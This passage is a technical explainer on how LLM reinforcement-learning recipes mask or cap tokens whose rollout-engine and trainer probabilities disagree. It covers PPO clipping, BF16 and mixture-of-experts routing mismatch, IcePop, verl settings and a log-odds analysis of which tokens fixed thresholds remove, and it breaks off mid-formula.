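# Rejecting Sampled Tokens by Probability-Ratio Threshold in LLM Reinforcement Learning: What It Removes and What It Biases

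## Why one sampled token has two probabilities

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train large language models that can already write to do mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers. The model answers a problem several times, a grader scores the answers, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make the better answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning uses the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or fragment of a word) when generating it. Modern training systems have two values for this probability because they run the model in two programs. The *rollout engine*, usually vLLM or SGLang, generates the answers quickly. The *trainer*, usually built on FSDP or Megatron, recomputes the answers' token probabilities and updates the weights. Even with identical weights and text, the two programs return slightly different probabilities, and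 occasionally very different ones. Many training recipes therefore discard tokens for which the ratio of the two values is extreme, which is called token masking or token-level rejection sampling.

### The training loop

One round of training runs as follows.

1. The rollout engine receives the current weights and a prompt, for instance a mathematics problem.
2. It samples several responses, one token at a time. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the engine draws one at random according to those probabilities.
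3. A reward function grades each finished response, often with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The trainer converts each reward into an *advantage*, a number for how much better the response did than expected.
5. The trainer runs the responses through its own copy of the model and computes the direction in which to change the weights.
6. The optimiser takes a step in that direction, and the system copies the new weights back to the rollout engine.

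Researchers call the model a *policy*, since it is a rule for choosing the next token, and the direction in step 5 the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common form:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\hat A_t\, u_t\right], \qquad u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

$a_t$ is the sampled token, $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives it after the preceding text, $\hat A_t$ is the advantage, and $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is an average over the sampled tokens. The factor $u_t$, called the *score*, is the change in the weights that would raise the token's log-probability fastest. Each token pushes the weights along its score if its advantage is positive and against it if its advantage is negative.

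The score averages to zero if the tokens come from the same distribution that the score differentiates, and much of the later argument relies on this property. If $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, then $\sum_v p_v \nabla \log p_v = \sum_v \nabla p_v = \nabla 1 = 0$, because the probabilities always sum to one. A reward that is the same for every token therefore has no effect on average, so subtracting a constant from the rewards doesn't change the expected update.

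Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes that constant from the other responses to the same prompt. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes out the usual advantage for a response $i$ with reward $r_i$, where the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives every token of a correct response an advantage of about 1.73 and every token of a wrong one about −0.58. Some versions only subtract the mean. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update after each round of sampling.

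### Clipping

A single update per round is wasteful when sampling is the slow part. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues from which GRPO descends, makes several updates on the same batch. After the first of these the weights are no longer those that produced the text, so PPO tracks the *update ratio*, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones:

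$$r_t = \pi_\theta(a_t)\,/\,\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t)$$

It then maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t \hat A_t,\ c_t \hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where $c_t$ is the update ratio limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the gradient vanishes once the ratio passes 1.2, as the update has already made the token likely enough. For a token with a negative advantage it vanishes below 0.8. A token whose probability has moved the wrong way keeps its full gradient, so that training can still pull it back. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

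All of this assumes that the denominator is the probability with which the token was actually sampled, which was safe to assume in 2017.

### Same weights, different numbers

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that it was no longer safe to assume that the sampling and training programs compute the same probabilities. They compared vLLM with FSDP on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and found that the two programs, loaded with the same weights, could assign significantly different probabilities to the same token. Some tokens had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP. Training that its operators believed to be *on-policy* (learning from the current model's own samples) was therefore *off-policy*, because the samples came from one distribution and the gradients from another. A month later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found the same gap after four of their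 GRPO runs on a 14-billion-parameter model collapsed. The runs had learned stably until their gradients suddenly exploded, and none of the standard fixes worked.

Most tokens are far less extreme. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines on one sentence of a response. The log-probabilities nearly match at most positions, but at one word the trainer's most probable token was a colon and a line break, whereas the rollout engine had continued the clause. In a training run on a smaller model, the average gap in log-probability was small in every batch, but the largest gap was close to 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

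The two probabilities differ partly because of rounding. A forward pass through a language model consists largely of long sums, and because computers store numbers with limited precision, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. BF16, the 16-bit format now standard in training, keeps 7 bits for the fraction, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If every intermediate result is rounded to BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

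The two engines add in different orders because they use different *kernels*, the low-level routines that run on the graphics processor. Inference engines tend to use libraries written for fast generation, which trainers cannot use. Inference engines also generate one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel. Even the same engine can give different results for the same input, because the number of requests in a batch can change which kernel runs and how it splits up the work. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines identifies varying batch size as the primary reason nearly all language-model services give non-deterministic output.

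How much these differences matter depends on numerical precision. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, call BF16 the root cause of the mismatch. The older FP16 format has 10 fraction bits, so the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.001, compared with about 1.008 for BF16. They report that switching to FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch, but that seems too strong as a general rule. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also tried FP16 and concluded that it reduces the mismatch without removing it. Many systems use lower precision instead, running the rollout engine in 8-bit numbers for speed. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the gap between an 8-bit rollout engine and a BF16 trainer grows with model size in mixture-of-experts models.

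Yu and colleagues worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which the two engines can also disagree about which parts of the network to run. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last place, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the engines then run different parts of the network. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They used a mixture-of-experts model in SGLang to answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then fed the text to Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the engines, a measure that is zero for identical distributions, was 0.0015,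 against 0.0006 for an ordinary (*dense*) model.

Yu and colleagues took a finer measurement, comparing the log-probabilities that the two engines gave to the likeliest candidate tokens at 6,000 positions:

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share of gaps above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest gap | 1.00 | 10.47 |

These figures alone do not show that routing explains the whole discrepancy. At positions where both engines chose the same experts in every layer, the standard deviation was still 0.240, three times the dense value. Yu and colleagues suspect that routing differences earlier in the text still affect these positions, but they could not isolate that effect. When Ma and colleagues recorded the rollout engine's routing choices and forced the trainer to repeat them throughout, the divergence fell to 0.00075,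 close to the dense level. This gives the suspicion some support, but it is only suggestive because the two groups used different models.

Longer responses also worsen the discrepancy between the two probabilities. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), at Ant Group, found that discrepancies were more widely spread at later positions in a response, even before training began.

### When the weights have moved

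Everything so far concerns *numerical mismatch*, the disagreement between two engines that hold the same weights. A token's probability also changes when training updates the model after the token was sampled. This change is called *policy drift*, and data affected by it is *stale*. Drift would occur even if both engines computed with perfect precision.

The oldest source of this lag is repeated updates on one batch. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain that the trainer usually splits a large batch into mini-batches and takes a gradient step on each, so the weights have already changed several times by the last mini-batch. Asynchronous systems add more lag because the rollout engine keeps generating while the trainer keeps updating, and the engine receives new weights only occasionally. A single long response can even span several versions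 of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the lag in these systems into what builds up while a response is being generated and what builds up while the finished response waits in a pool.

The two effects seem to grow differently. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the numerical part stayed roughly constant during training while the drift grew with every update. Their runs lasted 40 steps, on dense models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues saw the gap between the engines widen during training on mixture-of-experts models, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the size of the numerical mismatch depends on the current weights. The numerical error is probably close to constant in short runs on small dense models, but it would be risky to assume this elsewhere.

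### Three ratios

Separating the two effects takes three probabilities for the same token: the rollout engine's value when it sampled the token, the trainer's value under those same old weights, and the trainer's value under the current weights. With $\mu$ for the rollout engine and $\pi$ for the trainer, they give

$$\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta}(a_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t)}}_{\text{total ratio}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t)}}_{\text{mismatch ratio } k_t} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta}(a_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t)}}_{\text{update ratio } r_t}$$

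The total ratio is exactly the mismatch ratio times the update ratio, because the middle probability cancels. Suppose the rollout engine samples a token with probability 0.40, the trainer gives it 0.44 under the same weights, and two updates later the trainer gives it 0.55. The mismatch ratio is 0.44/0.40 = 1.10, the update ratio is 0.55/0.44 = 1.25, and the total ratio is 0.55/0.40 = 1.375. Zheng and colleagues state the decomposition in this form, and *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) and *Stale but Stable* (2026) use the same split for asynchronous training.

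PPO's standard clip acts only on the update ratio. At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, that ratio is exactly 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect, even on a token whose probabilities under the two engines differ by a factor of fifty.

To get the middle probability, the trainer must run the whole batch through the model once more, which Qi and colleagues put at about 25% of the training computation. Some systems skip this step. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, documents both options for verl, a widely used open-source training library. In "decoupled" mode, the trainer recomputes the probabilities before its updates begin. In "bypass" mode, it uses the rollout engine's recorded values as the old probabilities, which leaves only the total ratio. In asynchronous training, the trainer's weights may have changed since the response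 was written. The decoupled mode then recomputes the probability with newer weights than those that produced the sample, so the ratio that the software treats as mismatch also contains drift. No system can safely discard the rollout engine's recorded probability and reconstruct it later. The asynchronous method in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores the sampling probability with each response for this reason.

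### The exact correction and its variance

Statistics has a textbook remedy for samples that come from the wrong distribution, called importance sampling. Fix one position in a response. Let $q_v$ be the rollout engine's probability for token $v$, $p_v$ the trainer's, and $f(v)$ whatever the trainer wants to average, such as advantage times score. The trainer needs the average under $p$ but has samples from $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $q_v$ gives

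$$\sum_v p_v f(v) = \sum_v q_v \,\frac{p_v}{q_v}\, f(v)$$

The right-hand side is the average under $q$ of $f$ times the ratio $p_v/q_v$. The trainer therefore weights each sampled token by that ratio, which gives the correct average under $p$ as long as the rollout engine assigns nonzero probability to every token that the trainer does. When both engines have the same model parameters, this ratio is the mismatch ratio. The trainer treats it as a constant when computing gradients.

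If a token has a rollout probability of 0.001 and a trainer probability of 0.05, its weight is 0.05 / 0.001 = 50. Suppose $f$ is 1 for this token and 0 for all others, so that its correct average is 0.05. Without weights, the average of $f$ over samples from the rollout engine is 0.001, which is too low by a factor of 50. With weights, the average is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, so the correction is unbiased.

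But the estimate is right only on average. In 100 draws from this position, the token fails to appear about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. If it appears once, the estimate is 50/100 = 0.5, ten times too high. The variance per draw is 0.001 × 50² − 0.05², or about 2.5, compared with 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048, for draws from the trainer's own distribution. The trainer would therefore need about fifty times as many samples for the same accuracy, but it rarely has more than one at a given position, because responses soon diverge. When the rare token appears, its contribution to the gradient is multiplied by 50.

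Almost all of the trouble comes from weights above 1. If the two probabilities were swapped, the weight would be 0.02, and the token would nearly vanish from the update and add little variance. Yu and colleagues measured about 511,000 tokens on a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning and found that tokens with a mismatch ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the ratio's variance. The average squared weight, which governs the error of the corrected gradient, was above 22, compared with exactly 1 when every weight is left at 1. An earlier snapshot of the model had written the text, so the figure describes the engines' disagreement on somewhat stale responses, which asynchronous training also uses.

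Correcting each token separately is a compromise. The weight corrects the choice of the next token given the text so far, but the rollout engine generated that text too. A full correction multiplies the ratios of all tokens in the response, and the product can grow quickly. Li calculates that an average ratio of 1.1 per token gives about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. Zheng and colleagues justify the token-by-token version as an approximation. If every ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with small $\delta_t$, the product is close to $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, and the gradient of the per-token objective approximates that of the whole-response objective. This holds only if both the numerical mismatch and the drift are small. The approximation is least reliable for tokens with extreme ratios, which also cause the variance.

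An importance weight of 50 is also questionable because importance sampling treats the trainer's probability as correct. When two programs with the same model weights differ fiftyfold on a token, it is not obvious that the trainer's value is the correct one. Qi and colleagues point out that people will use the model through an inference engine anyway. Most training recipes therefore replace the exact correction with a threshold on the ratio, and either cap the importance weight of tokens that exceed it or drop those tokens.

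## How a ratio threshold decides which tokens to drop

The mildest threshold rule is *truncation*, which keeps every token and caps its importance weight at a fixed maximum $C$. A token with mismatch ratio $k$ gets the weight

$$\min(k, C)$$

With a cap of $C = 2$, a token with $k = 1.3$ keeps its weight of 1.3, and a token with $k = 50$ gets a weight of 2 instead of 50. Yao and colleagues proposed this remedy, which engineers usually call truncated importance sampling.

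Zhao and colleagues argued that a model trained with truncation may stop improving after a while, and proposed dropping the extreme tokens altogether. Their rule, IcePop, has a lower bound $\alpha$ and an upper bound $\beta$:

$$\mathcal M(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } \alpha \le k \le \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Ling Team, which includes Zhao and colleagues, used IcePop to train Ring-1T, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. The team's report, *Every Step Evolves* (2025), gives the quantity that training maximises. Without a penalty term whose coefficient the team set to zero, it is

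$$\hat{\mathbb E}_i\left[\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t \le T_i}\mathcal M(k_t)\,L_t\right]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb E}_i$ is an average over responses, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $L_t$ is the ordinary clipped PPO term for token $t$. A token outside the band therefore contributes nothing to the update, and a token inside it contributes its usual amount times $k$.

A *pure mask* uses the same band without the weight, so the factor is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. *Rollout Correction*, Li's usage guide for verl, lists this as a supported configuration. The mask removes the extreme disagreements and leaves the moderate ones uncorrected.

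*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open model for coding and tool use, with a *one-sided mask*. A token gets the factor 1 if $k$ is at most a threshold $H$ and 0 if it is larger, with no lower bound on $k$.

The table compares the four rules on five tokens, with $C = H = 2$ and a band from 0.5 to 2. The last four columns give the factor that multiplies each token's gradient.

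| Token | Rollout probability | Trainer probability | $k$ | Truncation | IcePop | Pure mask | One-sided mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The choice of rule makes little difference for a token like A and the most difference for C and D, which truncation counts double and the three masks drop.

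The lower bound makes little difference to token E under IcePop, because E's exact weight is only 0.05 and the token would contribute little anyway. The bound matters more when the kept tokens aren't weighted. The pure mask then removes E, whereas the one-sided mask gives it twenty times the weight that the exact correction would. ROME's recipe also has a weight that shrinks the gradient of unsuccessful responses, but that weight depends on policy drift, so it doesn't correct the disagreement between the engines.

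Unlike truncation, IcePop also has a jump in token weight at its upper bound. With Ring-1T's bound of 5, token C would keep its weight of 3. A token with $k = 4.99$ would have a weight of 4.99, but one with $k = 5.01$ would have a weight of 0. The tokens just below the upper bound therefore have the most influence on the update.

The same terms refer to slightly different rules in different libraries. *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, from the documentation of the training library Swift, defines a "mask" that has no lower bound and keeps the weight, so E would get 0.05. XTuner's truncation code also raises small weights to a lower limit, although its description mentions only the upper one. With limits of 0.5 and 2, E would get 0.5, ten times its exact weight.

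verl and XTuner both describe the dropping of tokens as "rejection sampling". The term is misleading. In the textbook algorithm, a program accepts or rejects each draw at random, with probabilities chosen so that the accepted draws follow the target distribution exactly. The filters here apply a fixed cut-off: a token with a given ratio always passes or always fails, and nothing ensures that the tokens that pass follow the trainer's distribution.

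Developers who prefer dropping to capping treat an extreme ratio as a sign of error. *Every Step Evolves* describes the gradients outside the band as noise. It also states a theorem that, under certain conditions, the KL divergence between the engines grows by at least a fixed factor with every training step, which is a reason to drop tokens on which the engines disagree strongly. Hu (2025), who recommends IcePop for mixture-of-experts models, calls the dropped samples "statistically unreliable". For whole responses, Li recommends capping when the data are clean and the mismatch is moderate, and dropping when samples with high weights are probably garbage. But an engineer can't tell from the ratio alone which of these situations applies.

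### From recorded probabilities to the loss

The verl code shows how a trainer applies these rules. The steps below follow the order of its decoupled mode, in which the trainer computes its own old probabilities before it starts updating. The example is token C, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.30.

1. The rollout engine records the log-probability of each token as it samples it. For token C this is log 0.10 = −2.303. The user has to switch the recording on.
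2. The trainer runs the finished response through its own copy of the model and gets log 0.30 = −1.204.
3. verl subtracts the first value from the second, which gives 1.099. It limits the difference to the range from −20 to 20 so that the next operation can't overflow, and takes the exponential, which gives $k = 3$.
4. verl applies the threshold. If the user has set a single number such as 2.0, it truncates, and token C gets a weight of 2. If the user has set a pair such as "0.5_5.0", it applies IcePop, and token C keeps its weight of 3.
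5. verl *detaches* the weight, which means that the gradient calculation treats it as a constant.
6. The trainer computes the PPO loss of the token, multiplies it by the weight and averages over the batch.

Detaching the ratio matters whenever it depends on the model's current parameters, as it does in bypass mode. Li explains why with a loss built from the product $w \log \pi$, where $w$ is the importance weight. Its derivative has two parts, $w \nabla \log \pi$ and $\log \pi \, \nabla w$. Only the first belongs to the policy gradient. The second would change the model to alter the correction factor rather than to improve its answers. In decoupled mode, the ratio compares two sets of stored numbers, so it is already constant.

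verl has a separate setting for dropping tokens, `rollout_rs`, which leaves the weights alone. It edits the *response mask*, a list of ones and zeros that marks which positions count in the loss. The list exists because responses differ in length, and the program fills the shorter ones with padding that it must ignore. A token that fails the threshold gets a zero, as if it were padding. With the importance weights switched off, this produces the pure mask. Users can also combine the two settings, for example by truncating the weights at 2 and removing every token outside a band.

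Bounds copied from a published recipe can accept a different range of $k$ in this setting. Li's mathematical description applies the bounds to $k$, but the option `token_k1` in verl's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025) compares them with $-\log k$, so they apply to $1/k$. This makes no difference for a band such as 0.5 to 2, because each bound is the reciprocal of the other. Ring-1T's bounds of 0.5 and 5, however, would accept values of $k$ from 0.2 to 2. Token C would fail, although it passes when the user enters the same bounds in the IcePop setting.

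The other token-level options in verl also keep a token only if its ratio $k$ falls within a band. `token_k2` drops a token if $\tfrac12(\log k)^2$ exceeds a limit. With a limit of 2, it accepts ratios from about 0.14 to 7.4, a much wider range than a user might guess from the number.

verl logs the rejected share for both settings, and for `rollout_rs` it also logs the share of responses that lost at least one token. The two figures can look very different. If one token in a thousand fails, independently of the others, then about 99% of responses with 5,000 tokens lose at least one.

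### Whether dropped tokens still count in the average

The loss is an average over tokens, so an implementation that drops tokens must either keep counting them in the denominator or exclude them. verl does either, depending on the setting. Li notes that IcePop weights leave the response mask unchanged, so a dropped token adds zero to the sum but still counts in the denominator. The `rollout_rs` setting removes the token from the mask, and verl's loss function by default divides by the number of ones in the mask. According to a comment in XTuner's code, which its developers adapted from verl, the purpose is to keep rejected samples from diluting the gradient.

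Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens and the filter drops 20. If the denominator still includes the dropped tokens, each remaining token keeps its weight of 1/1,000, and the batch as a whole has slightly less effect. If the denominator includes only the remaining tokens, each one's weight rises to 1/980, an increase of about 2%. In general, dropping a fraction $f$ of the tokens this way multiplies the weight of each remaining token by $1/(1-f)$. The increase is negligible when $f$ is 2%, but dropping half the tokens would double the weight of the rest.

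In distributed training, each processor sees only part of the batch, so the loss function can take the total token count as an input. In decoupled mode, verl writes the edited mask into the batch before the updates begin, so a count made after that point excludes the dropped tokens. In bypass mode, it computes the mask inside the loss function from the current probabilities, so a count made beforehand still includes the tokens that the mask will remove. The same setting can therefore normalise the loss differently in the two modes.

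When all tokens share one denominator, the choice of denominator changes the size of the update but not its direction. Even the change in size may matter little with an optimiser such as AdamW, which Ring-1T's developers used. AdamW divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor largely cancels. The factor would not cancel in this way if the share of rejected tokens jumped from batch to batch.

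The choice of divisor has a larger effect when the program first averages within each response. Suppose two responses have ten tokens each, and the filter drops five tokens from one of them. If the program divides by the original length, every remaining token in both responses has a weight of 1/10. If it divides by the number of remaining tokens, the five left in the filtered response each have a weight of 1/5, twice that of the tokens in the other response. One of verl's averaging options divides by the number of remaining tokens when `rollout_rs` has edited the mask.

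Published recipes differ on whether rejected tokens count in the denominator. The objectives in *Every Step Evolves* and *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agent tasks, divide by the full length of each response. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), which describes a small model that reads text in images, divides by the number of tokens in the group that pass the mask. If none pass, the trainer skips the update. verl-omni, a sister project of verl for image-generating diffusion models, keeps rejected samples in the denominator. Its guide, *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)*, warns that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the share of samples kept, and advises users to widen the band if the rejected share stays above about 10%.

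### How the mask differs from PPO clipping

The IcePop objective contains two thresholds, the mask on the mismatch ratio and PPO's clip on the update ratio. The clip depends on the sign of the advantage because it stops a token's gradient only if the update would push the probability further from its old value. The mask doesn't use the sign, so it drops token C whether the answer was right or wrong.

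The difference makes sense given what each ratio measures. The update ratio measures a change that training has made and can undo. A numerical mismatch does not come from those updates, and neither a positive nor a negative advantage would reliably reduce it, so the mask has no corrective gradient to keep.

The two thresholds also act at different times. The clip does nothing on the first update and removes more tokens as training on the batch continues. In decoupled mode, the trainer fixes the mask before the first update, so a token that fails is excluded from every update on that batch. The reasoning stage of GLM-5 has both thresholds in its formula, but its developers trained entirely on-policy. If each batch gets only one update, the update ratio stays at 1 and only the mask removes tokens.

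verl's PPO loss weakens this contrast with an extra limit called dual clipping, which also stops the gradient of a negative-advantage token once its update ratio exceeds 3. Tokens with very large ratios therefore get no gradient, whether their advantage is positive or negative.

In bypass mode, PPO's clip acts on the total ratio, which includes the mismatch. A token with a total ratio of 2.5 loses its gradient if the answer was right, but keeps it, multiplied by 2.5, if the answer was wrong. verl doesn't apply a separate importance weight, since that would count the ratio twice. It still applies the `rollout_rs` mask, which removes the token in both cases if 2.5 lies outside the band.

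### Published thresholds and who uses them

Most of the published bounds lie between 0.5 and 5.

| Recipe or library | Rule | Bounds on $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| *Every Step Evolves* (Ring-1T) | IcePop | 0.5 to 5 |
| *GLM-5* | IcePop | 0.5 to 2 |
| Li (verl's default threshold) | Truncation | Weight capped at 2 |
| Swift (default threshold) | Truncation or one-sided mask | Cap or upper bound of 2 |

Li gives 1.5 to 5 as the typical range for a cap on token weights, and 0.5 to 2 as an example of a band for the pure mask. GLM-5's band is symmetric in that it treats a doubling of the probability from rollout to trainer the same as a halving. Ring-1T's band is asymmetric. It keeps tokens whose trainer probability is up to five times the rollout probability, but rejects those whose trainer probability is less than half the rollout probability.

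Neither model's developers used the mask throughout training. Ring-1T's developers applied IcePop in the reasoning stage, where a program can check the answers, and list plain GRPO for the later stage on general tasks. GLM-5's developers used it for mathematics, science and programming problems, and again in a final stage in which earlier versions of the model act as teachers. For long agent tasks, which they trained asynchronously, they switched to a different two-sided limit that uses the recorded rollout probabilities and doesn't require tracking old versions of the model.

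Smaller projects also use the rule. Besides HunyuanOCR-1.5, *InftyThink+* (2026) adopts it for a model that reasons over several rounds, and *SciLENS* (2026) for agents that search for scientific evidence. Zhao and colleagues keep their own list of users, which also includes GLM-4.7, ERNIE-4.5-VL and the training library OpenRLHF. They list Kimi-K2.5, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2 only as reports that cite the method, which is weaker evidence of use.

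The adoption of these thresholds doesn't show that their particular values are right. The Ring-1T and GLM-5 reports state their bounds without deriving them, and an upper bound of 5 keeps tokens that a bound of 2 removes. Yu and colleagues object more generally that existing thresholds either treat every token the same way or do not follow from the statistics of the mismatch. A fixed band on $k$ allows the same range of ratios for a token with probability 0.001 as for one with probability 0.9, although the two engines' probabilities are not equally likely to differ by a factor of two in both cases.

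## Which tokens a fixed threshold removes

If the rollout engine gives a token a probability of 0.9, its mismatch ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, about 1.11, because the trainer's probability cannot exceed 1. A token with a rollout probability of 0.001 can have a ratio of up to 1,000. An upper bound of 2 therefore never removes the likely token, but it removes the rare one if the trainer's probability is more than 0.001 higher. Yu and colleagues derive an exact formula for this dependence by measuring the disagreement between the engines in log-odds.

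### From log-odds to the ratio

The odds of a token with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Log-odds suit this problem because adding 0.1 to one token's logit without changing the others adds exactly 0.1 to its log-odds, whether the token was rare or likely.

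Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for the sampled token, $q$ the rollout engine's, and $\varepsilon$ the difference in log-odds:

$$\varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Rearranging gives $(1-q)/q = e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)/p$. Since $1/q = 1 + (1-q)/q$, multiplying through by $p$ gives the mismatch ratio:

$$k = \frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

The disagreement affects the ratio only through the second term, which has a factor of $1-p$. When the trainer gives a token a probability near 1, that factor is close to zero and the ratio stays close to 1 unless $\varepsilon$ is very large. The next table applies the formula to three tokens with $\varepsilon = 2$, so the trainer's odds for each token are about 7.4 times the rollout engine's.

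| | Rare token | Middling token | Confident token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer probability $p$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Rollout probability $q$ | 0.0014 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Mismatch ratio $k$ | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.06 |

Ring-1T's band of 0.5 to 5 removes only the rare token, although the engines disagree by the same amount in log-odds on all three.

Solving the formula for $\varepsilon$ gives the disagreement at which each token fails. The rare token exceeds the upper bound of 5 when $\varepsilon$ is above 1.6, the middling one when it is above 2.2, and the confident one when it is above 6.0. The lower bound treats tokens even more unequally. Because the second term is always positive, $k$ is larger than $p$, so a lower bound of 0.5 can never remove a token to which the trainer gives a probability of 0.5 or more. The rare token fails it once $\varepsilon$ falls below −0.7. This fits what Yu and colleagues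 saw in their IcePop runs, where the mask mainly removed tokens with ratios under 0.5.

These three disagreements are equal in log-odds but not in probability, where the engines differ by 0.009 on the rare token, 0.38 on the mid-probability one and 0.06 on the high-probability one. Log-odds are the better scale for spotting numerical errors if errors of a given size in log-odds are about equally common at every probability, which can be checked by measurement.

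### How the disagreements are distributed

Yu and colleagues used vLLM to generate eight answers to each of 2,500 mathematics problems, then scored the same text with a separate program using the same weights. They did this for a small mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE, and for a dense model from the same family, with about 12 million tokens each. They also scored a text twice with the scoring program and got identical values, so none of the measured difference comes from random variation in that program.

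The tokens from the mixture-of-experts model were sorted into 18 groups by $1-p$. The median of $\varepsilon$ stayed within 0.006 of zero in every group. Its typical size (the median absolute deviation) varied by a factor of 1.8 across the groups, while that of $\log k$ varied by a factor of about 320,000. Part of the range for $\log k$ comes from near-certain tokens, whose stored log-probabilities are too coarse to be meaningful. Without those tokens, the factors are 1.3 for $\varepsilon$ and 115 for $\log k$. The results were similar in logs from training runs with SGLang and FSDP.

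Yu and colleagues also cite a rank correlation of −0.028 between $\varepsilon$ and $1-p$, but this is weak support because positive and negative errors would cancel even if their size depended strongly on probability. The correlation for the absolute value of $\varepsilon$, −0.12, is more informative and still small. The evidence is also weaker for rare tokens than for likely ones. The groups are evenly spaced in the logarithm of $1-p$, which puts tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.3 close together, since their values of $1-p$ are 0.99 and 0.7. The measurements therefore show that $\varepsilon$ behaves similarly for fairly likely and almost certain tokens, but they hardly separate unlikely tokens from very unlikely ones.

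The typical disagreement is small. What distinguishes mixture-of-experts models is the tail:

| | Dense | Mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 99.9th percentile of its absolute value | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Share of tokens above 1 in absolute value | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest absolute value | 2.13 | 19.38 |

A disagreement of 2, as in the three-token example, occurs about once in a thousand tokens on this mixture-of-experts model and almost never on the dense one.

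Differences in expert routing may account for part of the tail. On average, the two engines chose different experts in 3.7 of the model's 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The gap in log-probability was above 0.5 at 4.5% of the positions where they agreed in every layer and at 18.5% of those where they differed in seven or more. The pattern held when Yu and colleagues ignored near-ties between experts. This is only an association, because positions with many routing differences may be unusual in other ways.

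The tail is also what makes the exact importance-sampling correction fail. If no single token's gradient is longer than $b$ and the $n$ tokens in a batch are independent, the mean squared error of the exactly corrected gradient is at most

$$\frac{b^2}{n}\,\mathbb E\left[p^2 + 2p(1-p)e^{\varepsilon} + (1-p)^2e^{2\varepsilon}\right]$$

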